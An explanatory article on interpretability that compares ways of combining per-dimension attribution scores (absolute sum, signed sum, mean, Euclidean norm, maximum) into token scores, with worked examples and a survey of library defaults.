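# The sum of absolute values across embedding dimensions as a measure of token importance

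## Per-dimension scores and the need to combine them

The sum of absolute values across embedding dimensions is a rule for scoring the words in a language model's input. A model represents each word by a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and many methods for finding which words mattered to a prediction produce a score for every number in that list. Adding up a word's scores without their signs gives one figure for the word, known in mathematics as the L1 norm of the scores. One can instead add the scores with their signs, average them, take their Euclidean length or keep only the largest, and the choice can change which word ranks highest.

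This topic belongs to feature attribution, the part of interpretability research that divides a single prediction among the parts of the input. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices, including which reference input to compare with the real one. The five do not include how to combine the scores of a word's embedding dimensions, although this must also be chosen before the word can have a single score.

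### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) illustrates this with the six-word phrase "the service focuses on lossless audio". The WordPiece tokenizer turns it into seven tokens because it splits "lossless" into "loss" and "##less" (the hash marks show that a piece continues the word before it).

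Much of the research on attribution for text relies on BERT, a Google model (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) that uses the WordPiece tokenizer with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Many current models have far larger vocabularies.

Tokens are discrete, but a neural network computes with continuous quantities. The model therefore has a table with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and it looks up the matching row for each token in the text. That row is the token's embedding. Its values come from training, like the model's other parameters.

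In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, d is 768. Newer models have wider vectors. The eight open models in *From Associations to Activations* (2026) range from 3,072 dimensions in Falcon3-10B to 5,120 in phi-4, with 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. A 20-token sentence is therefore 15,360 numbers at the input to BERT-base and 81,920 at the input to Llama-3.1-8B.

In BERT, as Devlin and colleagues describe it, the vector that enters the network is the sum of three embeddings: one for the token, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to. The derivative of the output is the same with respect to the token's own embedding as with respect to the sum, so the choice between these two vectors matters only when a method multiplies the derivative by "the input".

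### Three methods that score each dimension

Here, x(t,k) is entry k of the embedding of token t, and f(x) is the output to explain. The output has to be a single number, which is the score of one class for a classifier and the score of one candidate word for a model that predicts the next word. This score can be either a probability or a logit (the unbounded score from which the model computes the probability). In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) test both.

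Nobody can nudge a token slightly and watch the output, but one can nudge an entry of its embedding. The raw gradient records what happens then:

$$g(t,k)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x(t,k)}$$

If x(t,k) rises by a small amount δ while everything else stays fixed, the output changes by about g(t,k)·δ. Each token has d such derivatives, one for each entry. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) borrowed this technique from computer vision in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They noted that the basic unit in language is a word's whole vector, while in vision it is a single pixel.

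A raw gradient is a rate, that is, output per unit of embedding. It does not depend directly on how large the entry is. Gradient times input brings the size in:

$$a(t,k)=x(t,k)\cdot g(t,k)$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explains the appeal of this product by analogy with linear models. People debugging a linear model routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what the feature contributed, and the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network. Multiplying the gradient, which is a rate of change, by the feature's value gives an amount of output.

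The analogy fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though the output is higher than at x = 0.

Integrated gradients, the method which the same authors proposed, avoids the problem by collecting gradients along the way. It needs a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information. One moves in a straight line from b to the real input x, averages the gradient over the whole path, and multiplies by the distance covered in each dimension:

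$$a(t,k)=\bigl(x(t,k)-b(t,k)\bigr)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x(t,k)}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which is the full rise of the function.

In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

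For text, they recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. No real token has that embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance. Bastings and colleagues list other baselines in use, such as the average embedding or the embedding of the placeholder for a masked word.

Integrated gradients also has a property called completeness. The attributions add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

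$$\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{d} a(t,k)=f(x)-f(b)$$

Negative attributions reduce this total. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as giving meaning to an attribution's size and sign, because each attribution is a positive or negative share of a known difference. Raw gradients don't guarantee completeness, and neither does gradient times input in general. For the flattened function, gradient times input gives an attribution of 0, although the difference is 1. Gradient times input does satisfy completeness for a linear function with no constant term and a baseline of zero. The gradient is the same at every point on the path, so averaging doesn't change it, and gradient times input equals integrated gradients.

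The theorem behind completeness treats the input as one long list of numbers. It does not group those numbers into tokens, so it does not determine what a token's score should be.

### From d scores to one

All three methods produce a table with one row per token and d columns. Below, a(t,k) denotes an entry in this table, whichever method produced it.

When there are few dimensions, one can look at all the scores directly. Li and colleagues did this for their sentiment models, whose word vectors had 60 dimensions. They printed heatmaps with a row for each word and a column for each dimension, and in "I hate the movie" the row for "hate" stood out. For a second model, with 1,000 dimensions, they printed one averaged value per word.

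The same problem arises on a smaller scale with images, because a colour pixel has three channels. Sundararajan and colleagues combined the channels before they drew their pictures. An embedding with 768 dimensions has far more scores to combine, and most uses of attribution, such as ranking words or colouring them by importance, need a single number for each word.

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, call the step from columns to a single number a composition scheme. A more common word is aggregation. Five aggregations cover most of what researchers do:

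| Aggregation | Score of token t | Can be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute sum (L1 norm) | $\sum_k \lvert a(t,k)\rvert$ | no |
| Signed sum | $\sum_k a(t,k)$ | yes |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k a(t,k)$ | yes |
| Euclidean norm (L2 norm) | $\sqrt{\sum_k a(t,k)^2}$ | no |
| Largest absolute entry | $\max_k \lvert a(t,k)\rvert$ | no |

The mean in this table keeps the signs, so it equals the signed sum divided by d. Since d is the same for every token, the mean and the signed sum rank tokens identically. Some researchers average the absolute values instead, which for the same reason gives the same ranking as the absolute sum. A paper may use "mean" for either, so its definition is worth checking.

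Papers combine per-dimension scores in different ways even when they use the same method. For the raw gradient, Bastings and colleagues found earlier papers that used the absolute sum or the mean absolute value, others that used the Euclidean norm, and one that used the signed mean. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, list nearly the same options and add that the absolute sum and the Euclidean norm cannot distinguish words that support a prediction from words that count against it. The absolute sum is popular partly because it is simple.

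The aggregation step in gradient times input is easy to overlook because it is often part of the definition. Both Bastings and colleagues and Lopardo and colleagues define the method as the dot product of a token's gradient with its embedding, which is the signed sum of the per-dimension products. Bastings and colleagues also write integrated gradients as a dot product. If a paper reports "gradient times input" without further detail, its scores are therefore most likely signed sums. Somebody who takes the per-dimension products from a software library and adds up their absolute values is computing a different quantity under the same name.

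The choice is also built into software. According to the tutorial *Salience Maps for Text*, the Learning Interpretability Tool, a program that displays attributions, uses the Euclidean norm for the raw gradient and gives signed scores for gradient times input and integrated gradients. It colours signed and unsigned scores on different scales.

Such differences occur in real sentences. Bastings and colleagues ran four attribution methods on one film review and one BERT classifier. The token "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from the Euclidean norm of the raw gradient and the lowest from gradient times input, while integrated gradients put it in the middle. Someone checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could have concluded either that it did or that it didn't, depending on the method. However, the comparison changes both the method that produces the per-dimension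 scores and the rule that combines them, so isolating the rule's effect requires holding the method fixed.

### A four-token example

A model small enough to work out by hand makes this possible. Its embeddings have four dimensions, and its input consists of four tokens:

- A = (3, −3, 2, −2)
- B = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- C = (−1, −1, −1, −1)
- D = (3.5, 0, 0, 0)

The model adds the four embeddings and takes the dot product of the result with a weight vector w:

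$$f = w\cdot(A+B+C+D),\qquad w=(1,1,1,1)$$

The sum of the embeddings is (6.5, −3, 2, −2), so the output is 3.5.

The derivative of f with respect to entry k of any token is the weight of that dimension, and every weight is 1. The raw gradient is therefore (1, 1, 1, 1) for every token, so any aggregation of it gives all tokens the same score. The absolute sum, for example, is always 4. Gradient times input multiplies each entry by 1, so a token's attributions are the entries of its embedding. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same attributions because the model is linear and has no constant term. The sixteen attributions add up to 3.5, which equals the model's output minus its baseline output of 0, so completeness also holds.

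A different baseline would change the scores. If the baseline were (1, 1, 1, 1) for every token, B would score zero in every dimension because it would equal the baseline.

For gradient times input, the five aggregations give these scores:

| Token | Attributions | Absolute sum | Signed sum | Mean | Euclidean norm | Largest absolute entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3, 2, −2) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.10 | 3 |
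| B | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | 4 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | (3.5, 0, 0, 0) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.875 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Every column is computed from the same sixteen attributions, but three different tokens rank first. A ranks first by the absolute sum, with 10, well ahead of the rest, and D ranks last. B ranks first by the signed sum and the mean, with D close behind. A ranks first and D second by the Euclidean norm, while D ranks first, ahead of A, by the largest absolute entry.

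Token A has the widest spread. Its absolute sum is two and a half times that of B or C, the next highest, but its signed sum is zero because its positive and negative entries cancel. B and C have the same score in every column that ignores signs, but their signed sums are 4 and −4. When tokens are ranked by the size of the signed sum, as people do when they care about influence in either direction, B and C tie for first and A comes last.

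## What the sum of absolute values measures and why it is used

### From pixels to words

The absolute sum came to language models from research on images, and the rule changed on the way. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on an image classifier. They started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

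$$S_c(I)\approx w^\top I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

In the first-order Taylor expansion of the class score, each pixel's weight is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues therefore scored each pixel by the absolute value of its derivative. They also interpreted the pixels with the largest absolute derivatives as those that need to change least to affect the class score most.

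A grey-scale pixel has one derivative, so it needs no aggregation. A colour pixel has three, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value rather than the sum. Xplique, a current attribution library, still takes the maximum over the colour channels for images.

The resulting maps contained information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to build a simple localisation procedure without training on marked object positions. Its error rate in a 2013 challenge was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which did use such training. But the maps took the maximum over three channels, so this result is not direct evidence for summing over hundreds of embedding dimensions.

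Li and colleagues applied the method to text, using the same Taylor expansion with a word's embedding in place of the image. They defined the saliency of a dimension as the absolute value of the derivative with respect to that dimension, and interpreted it as how sensitive the final decision is to a change there. Their formula does not combine these values into a score for the whole word, and their sentiment heatmaps show each dimension separately.

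Li and colleagues give one value per word only in their figure for the 1,000-dimensional model, where they call it the "magnitude of average saliency value". The phrase is ambiguous. If saliency means the absolute derivative, as in their formula, the value is the sum of the absolute derivatives divided by 1,000. If it means the signed derivative, the value is the absolute value of the mean derivative, which can be near zero even for a word with large derivatives. They never mention an L1 norm.

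In an early follow-up, *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, Aubakirova and Bansal (2016) also did not compute a score for each word. They drew the same kind of heatmap for a network that classifies requests as polite or impolite, and compared words by looking at the rows. They observed, for instance, that "help" stood out more than "please".

Later papers nevertheless credit Li and colleagues with a word score. Bastings and colleagues attribute both the mean absolute value and the L1 norm to them. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, cite Simonyan and colleagues and Li and colleagues for scores based on the norm of the gradient, then score tokens with the L1 norm without explaining why they prefer it to another norm. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the same L1 formula,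 followed by Yin and Neubig's extension of it. The citations for the absolute sum therefore lead back to Simonyan and colleagues' maximum over colour channels and Li and colleagues' heatmaps.

### Reasons for the shortcut

The practical case for the absolute sum is easy to make. If `a` is an array with one row per token and one column per dimension, the whole rule is one line of code:

`scores = abs(a).sum(axis=-1)`

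Computing the sum of absolute values requires no further runs of the model. For the raw gradient, one backward pass gives all the derivatives, and the only remaining step is to add up their absolute values.

The scores are also easy to draw. They are never negative, so one colour is enough, with darker shades for higher scores. Signed scores take a little more work. *Integrated gradients for text classification on the IMDB dataset*, Seldon's worked example for the Alibi explanation library, finds the largest absolute score, builds a colour scale that is symmetric around zero, and assigns green to words with positive scores and pink to words with negative ones. Readers then have to keep track of which class the green words support.

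A more substantial reason is that positive and negative attributions don't cancel. A token's absolute sum is zero only if all its attributions are zero. Someone looking for every token that affects the output, in either direction, won't miss one whose positive and negative attributions add up to zero.

Scores also add across tokens. If a tokenizer splits a word into two pieces, the sum of absolute values over all the dimensions of both pieces equals the sum of the two pieces' scores, so one can add token scores to get a word score without returning to the individual dimensions. The signed sum also has this property, but the Euclidean norm doesn't.

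Captum's *attribution algorithms*, an overview page for a library that explains PyTorch models, repeats the argument from the Taylor expansion. The derivatives are the coefficients of a linear approximation, and their absolute values can represent importance. This justifies a score for each dimension, but it doesn't explain why the scores should be added or what the total means. The answer depends on whether the attributions are raw gradients or gradients multiplied by the input.

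### The raw gradient: a worst case

For the raw gradient, the absolute sum has an exact meaning. Let g be the gradient for one token, and suppose that each entry of the token's embedding may move up or down by at most ε. Call the movements δ₁ to δ_d. To first order, the output changes by

$$\Delta f\approx\sum_{k=1}^{d} g_k\,\delta_k$$

No term in this sum can exceed ε|g_k|, because δ_k is at most ε in size. The whole sum therefore cannot exceed ε times the absolute sum. It reaches this limit if every entry moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the output, that is, up where the derivative is positive and down where it is negative:

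$$\max_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{k=1}^{d} g_k\,\delta_k=\varepsilon\sum_{k=1}^{d}|g_k|$$

Reversing all the movements lowers the output by the same amount.

If the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5, 0) and ε is 0.1, the absolute sum is 3.5, so the largest possible increase in the output is 0.35. Raising the embedding's first and third entries by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 produces this increase, with contributions of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. The fourth entry has no effect. Raising all four entries by 0.1 increases the output by only 0.15, which is 0.1 times the signed sum.

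To raise the output by a given amount Δ, each entry must be free to move by at least Δ divided by the absolute sum. A token with a large absolute sum therefore needs only a small change to its embedding. This extends the second interpretation that Simonyan and colleagues gave for pixels from one number to a whole vector. Their maximum over channels corresponds to the case where only one channel may change.

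Yin and Neubig's contrastive version has the same meaning for a pair of outputs. To explain why a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" instead of "crying", they subtract the gradient for "crying" from the gradient for "barking" and sum the absolute values of the difference. Multiplied by ε, this sum gives the largest first-order change in the gap between the two words' scores. It doesn't show which word the token favors, although Yin and Neubig describe it as the token's influence in raising one word while lowering the other. Swapping "barking" and "crying" changes the sign of every entry of the difference but leaves every token's sum the same. They left both the ordinary and the contrastive gradient norm out of their user study, partly because these scores give no direction and partly because they matched known grammatical evidence less well than the other methods on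 two of three measures.

The worst case assumes that all d entries move independently, that each has the same limit, and that each moves in its most effective direction. The resulting embedding will rarely match that of any token in the vocabulary, so the score does not predict the effect of replacing the word with another. The formula also holds only for small movements, unless the model is linear.

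A token's contribution to a prediction can differ from the prediction's sensitivity to small changes in the token's embedding. Li and colleagues found an example of this in a simple recurrent network, a model that reads a sentence one word at a time. The network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the derivatives were large only in the second clause. The network classified that clause alone as positive, so for the full sentence it must have used the first clause, where the derivatives were small. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for a highly nonlinear model.

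Taking absolute values doesn't fix this, because the absolute values of many small derivatives usually have a small sum too. It also doesn't help when the gradient is zero. According to the tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, there is no simple way to tell whether a token with zero gradient is irrelevant or the function is just flat at that point.

### Gradient times input: a gross amount

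When the attributions are the products x(t,k)·g(t,k), the same rule measures something else. Each product is a first-order estimate of what one dimension contributes to the output. For a single token, let P be the total of its positive products and N the total size of its negative ones. Then

$$\sum_k a(t,k)=P-N,\qquad \sum_k |a(t,k)|=P+N$$

The signed sum is a net amount and the absolute sum is a gross amount, much as a country's trade balance is exports minus imports and its total trade is exports plus imports. For token A in the four-token example, P and N are both 5, so its net contribution is 0 and its gross contribution is 10. The same holds for integrated gradients, where P and N are contributions relative to the baseline.

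There is a worst case for these products too, but it involves a different movement. Suppose that each entry may change by at most a fixed fraction ε of its own size, so that large entries may move further than small ones. The largest first-order change is then

$$\varepsilon\sum_k |x(t,k)\,g(t,k)|$$

In the four-token model, the ranking depends on how far each entry may change. The absolute sum of the raw gradient is 4 for every token, so if every entry may move by 0.1, each token can raise the output by 0.4 and the tokens tie. If every entry may instead change by 10 per cent of its size, A can raise the output by 1, B and C by 0.4 each, and D by 0.35. These amounts are the absolute sums of gradient times input, divided by ten.

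The tie also occurs in nonlinear models that add up the token embeddings and compute their output from the total. The same small change to any embedding changes the total equally, so every token has the same gradient, and no aggregation of the raw gradients can rank the tokens. A Transformer such as BERT treats positions differently and lets tokens interact, so its gradients vary from token to token. These gradients measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change at each position, and they depend only indirectly on the size of the embedding there.

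The two scores can also rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose one token has the embedding (0.1, 0.1) and the gradient (5, −5), while another has the embedding (4, 4) and the gradient (1, 1). The absolute sums of the raw gradients are 10 and 2, so the first token ranks higher because the output is more sensitive to its embedding. The absolute sums of the products of gradient and embedding are 1 and 8, so the second token ranks higher because its dimensions contribute more. A paper that reports "the L1 norm of the attributions" therefore has to state whether the attributions are raw gradients or products.

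### Absolute values inside a reported mean

A token score can be a sum of absolute values without being described as one. Captum's Saliency method computes the gradient for each embedding dimension and, according to the documentation, returns absolute values by default through its `abs` setting. The source code takes the absolute value of each entry but doesn't combine the entries. The user gets d non-negative numbers per token and has to aggregate them, so a user who adds them up is computing a sum of absolute values.

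If the user now averages these numbers, the result is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_k |g(t,k)|$$

Captum's default output contains absolute values, so averaging it across dimensions gives the mean absolute value, which ranks tokens the same way as the absolute sum. A researcher who overlooks this setting may report the result as the mean of the signed gradient. For the gradient (3, −3, 2, −2), the signed mean is 0, but the mean of Captum's default output is 2.5. Similarly, a researcher who sums the output may mistake an absolute sum for a signed one. The setting doesn't affect the Euclidean norm or the largest absolute entry, since neither depends on the signs.

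*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) compares attribution methods on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. It aggregates the dimensions of each word by the mean, without taking absolute values, and by the Euclidean norm. The two aggregations gave almost the same results for Saliency but very different results for the other gradient methods. Zaman and Belinkov explain that Saliency returns absolute values, which makes its mean analogous to an L1 aggregation.

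They noticed because they had tested both aggregations on several methods. With only one method and one aggregation, the absence of negative scores may be the only odd thing in the results. Researchers who report a mean or sum of raw gradients should therefore give the library call and its settings along with the formula.

### Defaults in current software

Other tools make different choices, and a name like "gradient" or "saliency" doesn't identify them.

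ferret, a library for explaining Transformer models, builds its gradient method on Captum. By default it multiplies the gradient by the input and adds up the products, which gives a signed sum. A setting called `multiply_by_inputs` turns the multiplication off. The code then calls Captum's Saliency without changing the `abs` setting, and adds up what comes back. The line that does the adding is the same in both cases, but its result is now an absolute sum. The label on the output changes from "Gradient (x Input)" to "Gradient", with no mention of absolute values.

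ferret's integrated gradients have a setting with the same name, and there the signs survive. Turning the multiplication off leaves the averaged gradients, which ferret adds up as they are. A user who turns it off for both methods in order to compare them fairly will thus be comparing an absolute sum with a signed one.

In the Alibi example, the library returns an array of attributions for 10 film reviews, with 100 words per review and 50 dimensions per word. The example's own code then adds each word's 50 values, keeping their signs. The methods in the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial do not include an absolute sum.

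Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) present *Interpreto*, a newer library for language models that multiplies gradients by the input by default. They consider the product formally justified. The default applies even to the method that the library calls Saliency, so "Saliency" refers to absolute derivatives in Captum but to a product with the input in Interpreto. The documentation page for Interpreto's *Saliency* describes reducing the vector to a token score, "e.g., via norm with the embedding", which leaves unclear whether the signs are kept. The page also lists an aggregation setting whose default is the mean, but this setting combines token scores into scores for words or sentences, not values across embedding dimensions.

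| Tool | Method and setting | Score for a token |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Saliency, default | none: d absolute derivatives for the user to combine |
| ferret | Gradient, default | signed sum of gradient times input |
| ferret | Gradient, multiplication off | absolute sum of the raw gradient |
| ferret | Integrated gradients, default | signed sum |
| Seldon's Alibi example | Integrated gradients | signed sum |
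| Learning Interpretability Tool | Raw gradient | Euclidean norm |
| Interpreto | Saliency, default | gradient times input, with a loosely described reduction |

Of these tools, only Interpreto produces an absolute sum as its default token score. Users of the others get one by changing a setting or by aggregating Captum's output themselves, and in both cases they may not know that they are using an absolute sum.

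### A current use: tracing errors between agents

Some researchers still openly choose the absolute sum. *GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find which part of a multi-agent system caused an error. In such a system, several language models with different instructions pass text to one another. One of the systems in the paper handles travel enquiries. A manager assigns tasks, separate workers deal with hotels, trains and other domains, and a responder writes the reply. When the reply is wrong, someone has to decide which model's instructions to change.

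Gradient-Based Connections (GBC) explains each agent's output in terms of the texts the agent received from earlier agents. It computes the gradient of the output's probability with respect to the embeddings of those texts, then sums the absolute values across embedding dimensions for each token. The mean or maximum of these sums over all the tokens in a text gives one weight for each earlier agent. By default, GBC keeps only each agent's strongest connection and follows these connections backwards from the error. Another language model then uses the resulting path to rewrite the agents' instructions.

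Two other versions use the dot product of gradient and embedding instead of the absolute sum, and again take the mean or the maximum over tokens. Yang and colleagues tested all four versions with Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on the benchmarks MultiWOZ and τ-bench. MultiWOZ is a set of dialogues about travel and leisure bookings. Its joint goal accuracy measures how often the system correctly records everything the user wants, and its success score measures how often the system supplies the requested information. In τ-bench, agents use tools to serve retail customers, and the overall reward requires both correct actions and complete answers.

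| Weight for an earlier agent | Joint goal accuracy, Qwen / Llama | Success, Qwen / Llama | τ-bench reward, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 28.9 / 24.3 | 80 / 57 | 13.0 / 6.1 |
| Mean of absolute sums | 54.4 / 28.6 | 94 / 7 | 13.9 / 8.7 |
| Maximum of absolute sums | 53.0 / 36.7 | 95 / 54 | 24.3 / 9.6 |
| Mean of dot products | 51.9 / 39.0 | 83 / 59 | 24.3 / 8.7 |
| Maximum of dot products | 51.0 / 38.9 | 86 / 62 | 17.4 / 9.6 |

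On MultiWOZ, the absolute sums did best for Qwen but worse than the dot products for Llama. Llama's success rate fell from 57 to 7 with the mean of absolute sums. On τ-bench, neither rule was clearly better.

Yang and colleagues also checked how often the paths included the workers responsible for the dialogue's domains. The two versions with absolute sums did best for both models, and the researchers offer this as the explanation for the better task results. That explanation fits Qwen but not Llama, whose joint goal accuracy was higher with dot products even though its paths were more accurate with absolute sums. Finding the right agent evidently doesn't guarantee better rewritten instructions.

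The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the signs, because switching from the absolute sum of the gradient to the dot product both restores the signs and multiplies the gradient by the embedding. Testing the absolute sum of gradient times input as well would have separated the two changes.

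## What is lost when the signs are dropped

Summing absolute values discards whether a token raises or lowers the output and how much its dimensions offset each other. If all of a token's attributions are negative, there is no offsetting, so only the direction is lost. If half are positive and half negative, the token's net effect may be close to zero even though the absolute sum is large.

### Recovering the two totals

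The absolute sum is P + N and the signed sum is P − N, where P is again the total of a token's positive attributions and N the size of its negative total. Neither sum alone determines P and N, but the two together do:

$$P=\frac{(P+N)+(P-N)}{2},\qquad N=\frac{(P+N)-(P-N)}{2}$$

A token with an absolute sum of 10 and a signed sum of 2 has positive attributions totaling 6 and negative attributions totaling −4. Both sums come from the same array of attributions, so reporting the signed sum as well adds only one column to a table.

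The cancellation ratio is the fraction of the gross amount that survives the offsetting:

$$\frac{|P-N|}{P+N}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the nonzero attributions have the same sign and 0 if the positive and negative ones cancel exactly. For the token with P = 6 and N = 4, it is 0.2. It is undefined for a token whose attributions are all zero. The name can cause confusion because Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use "cancellation ratio" for one minus a fraction of this kind. Their ratio is 1 when cancellation is complete, and the terms that cancel come from different prompts instead of different dimensions.

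A ratio near zero is easy to overinterpret because it can result from two strong, opposing effects or from hundreds of small, unrelated ones. For example, if a token has 768 attributions of equal size whose signs are independent coin flips, the ratio is about 0.03 on average, so the absolute sum is roughly 35 times as large as a typical signed sum. P and N also depend on the choice of coordinate axes, although for gradient times input their difference does not.

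### The four tokens again

In the four-token model from earlier, the output is the sum of all the entries of all the embeddings, which is 3.5 when every token is present. One can check each token's score by removing the token, which means replacing its embedding with zeros.

| Token | P | N | Absolute sum | Signed sum | Cancellation ratio | Output without the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
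| A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 1 | 7.5 |
| D | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |

Token A has by far the largest absolute sum, but removing it does not change the output. B and C both have an absolute sum of 4, even though removing B lowers the output by 4 and removing C raises it by 4. Each token's signed sum equals its effect on the output, as it always does in a linear model with a baseline of zero.

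The absolute sums add up to 21.5, about six times the 3.5 that completeness requires. Whenever the per-dimension attributions satisfy completeness, the absolute sums obey only an inequality:

$$|f(x)-f(b)|\ \le\ \sum_t\sum_k |a(t,k)|$$

The two sides are equal only if no attribution anywhere in the input has the opposite sign to another.

Rescaling the absolute sums doesn't turn them into shares of the prediction. Dividing each by their total, 21.5, gives percentages that add up to 100, but A gets 47 per cent despite contributing nothing to the output. D gets only 16 per cent, although its contribution equals the entire output of 3.5 because B and C offset each other.

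### Absolute values before or after adding

Two lines of code that look almost alike give different scores:

`abs(a).sum(axis=-1)`

`abs(a.sum(axis=-1))`

The upper line takes absolute values and then adds, which gives P + N. The lower line adds and then takes the absolute value, which gives |P − N|. This second score loses the direction but keeps the effect of cancellation. For token A the results are 10 and 0. For B, C and D the two scores agree, because nothing cancels in those tokens. |P − N| can therefore be used to rank tokens by strength of influence, regardless of direction, without counting offsetting dimensions as influence.

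Published descriptions can blur the difference, because "the input" may refer to something other than the embedding. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, describe a token by a one-hot vector. This vector has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word in question and 0 everywhere else, and multiplying it by the embedding table picks out the word's embedding. Raising the 1 to 1 + δ multiplies the whole embedding by 1 + δ. Entry k of the embedding then rises by δ·x(t,k), and the output changes by about

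$$\delta\sum_k x(t,k)\,g(t,k)$$

The derivative with respect to the single nonzero entry is therefore the signed sum of gradient times input. Ding and colleagues consider this a more principled word score than the mean absolute gradient because it follows from the choice of input and needs no separate rule for combining dimensions.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also uses one-hot inputs, so the norm runs over the vocabulary. Multiplying by a one-hot vector leaves only one entry, and both the L1 norm and the Euclidean norm equal its absolute value. By Ding and colleagues' derivation, that entry is P − N. An "L1 norm of input times gradient" is therefore |P − N| if the input is a one-hot vector and P + N if it is an embedding. The paper tests both the signed and absolute versions of this score.

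Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value at yet another level, that of the prompt pair. They study attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how a model's output would change if one component's activity were replaced with its activity on a different prompt. For each pair of prompts, the estimate is the dot product of the change in activity and the gradient, so the contributions of the component's dimensions add with their signs. They take the absolute value of that estimate and then average over many pairs. If they averaged first, a component that raises the output on some prompts and lowers it on others could score near zero. They frequently saw such cancellation across prompts, though they did not measure how much their choice of order improved the results.

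### The case for ignoring the signs

The best argument for the absolute sum is still that positive and negative values can cancel in the signed sum and hide a token. Kramár and colleagues face a similar risk on a large scale. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations that one might want to replace and test. They therefore rank components by estimated effect and run the real test only on those near the top. An overestimated component gets an unnecessary test, but an underestimated one may never be tested.

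Estimates of a sum go wrong most easily when its terms nearly cancel. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of its true value.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts cancellation between paths. It computes a separate estimate for each blocked layer and averages the absolute values of these estimates. Of the neurons whose rankings it corrected, three stood out. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect if cancellation had hidden them. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between its direct and indirect effects cannot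 explain why it was misranked. Within each estimate, GradDrop still adds the dimensions with their signs, so it supports the concern about cancellation more than it supports using an absolute sum over dimensions to fix it.

For embedding dimensions, a function of two variables makes the same point. Suppose that the input is a single token with the embedding (x, y) = (1, 1), and that the model computes

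$$f(x,y)=2x-y^2$$

The output is 1 when the embedding is (1, 1) and falls to 0 when the embedding becomes (0, 0). The gradient at (1, 1) is (2, −2), so gradient times input is also (2, −2). Its signed sum is 0, which suggests that the token has no effect. The absolute sum is 4, so anyone ranking tokens by it would notice this one.

But the error comes from the local gradient, not from the signs. The slope of −y² is 0 at y = 0 and −2 at y = 1, and averages −1 between them. Gradient times input multiplies the whole distance by the slope at y = 1, which doubles the effect of y. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline use the average slope instead and give (2, −1). These signed values sum to 1, which is exactly the effect of removing the token.

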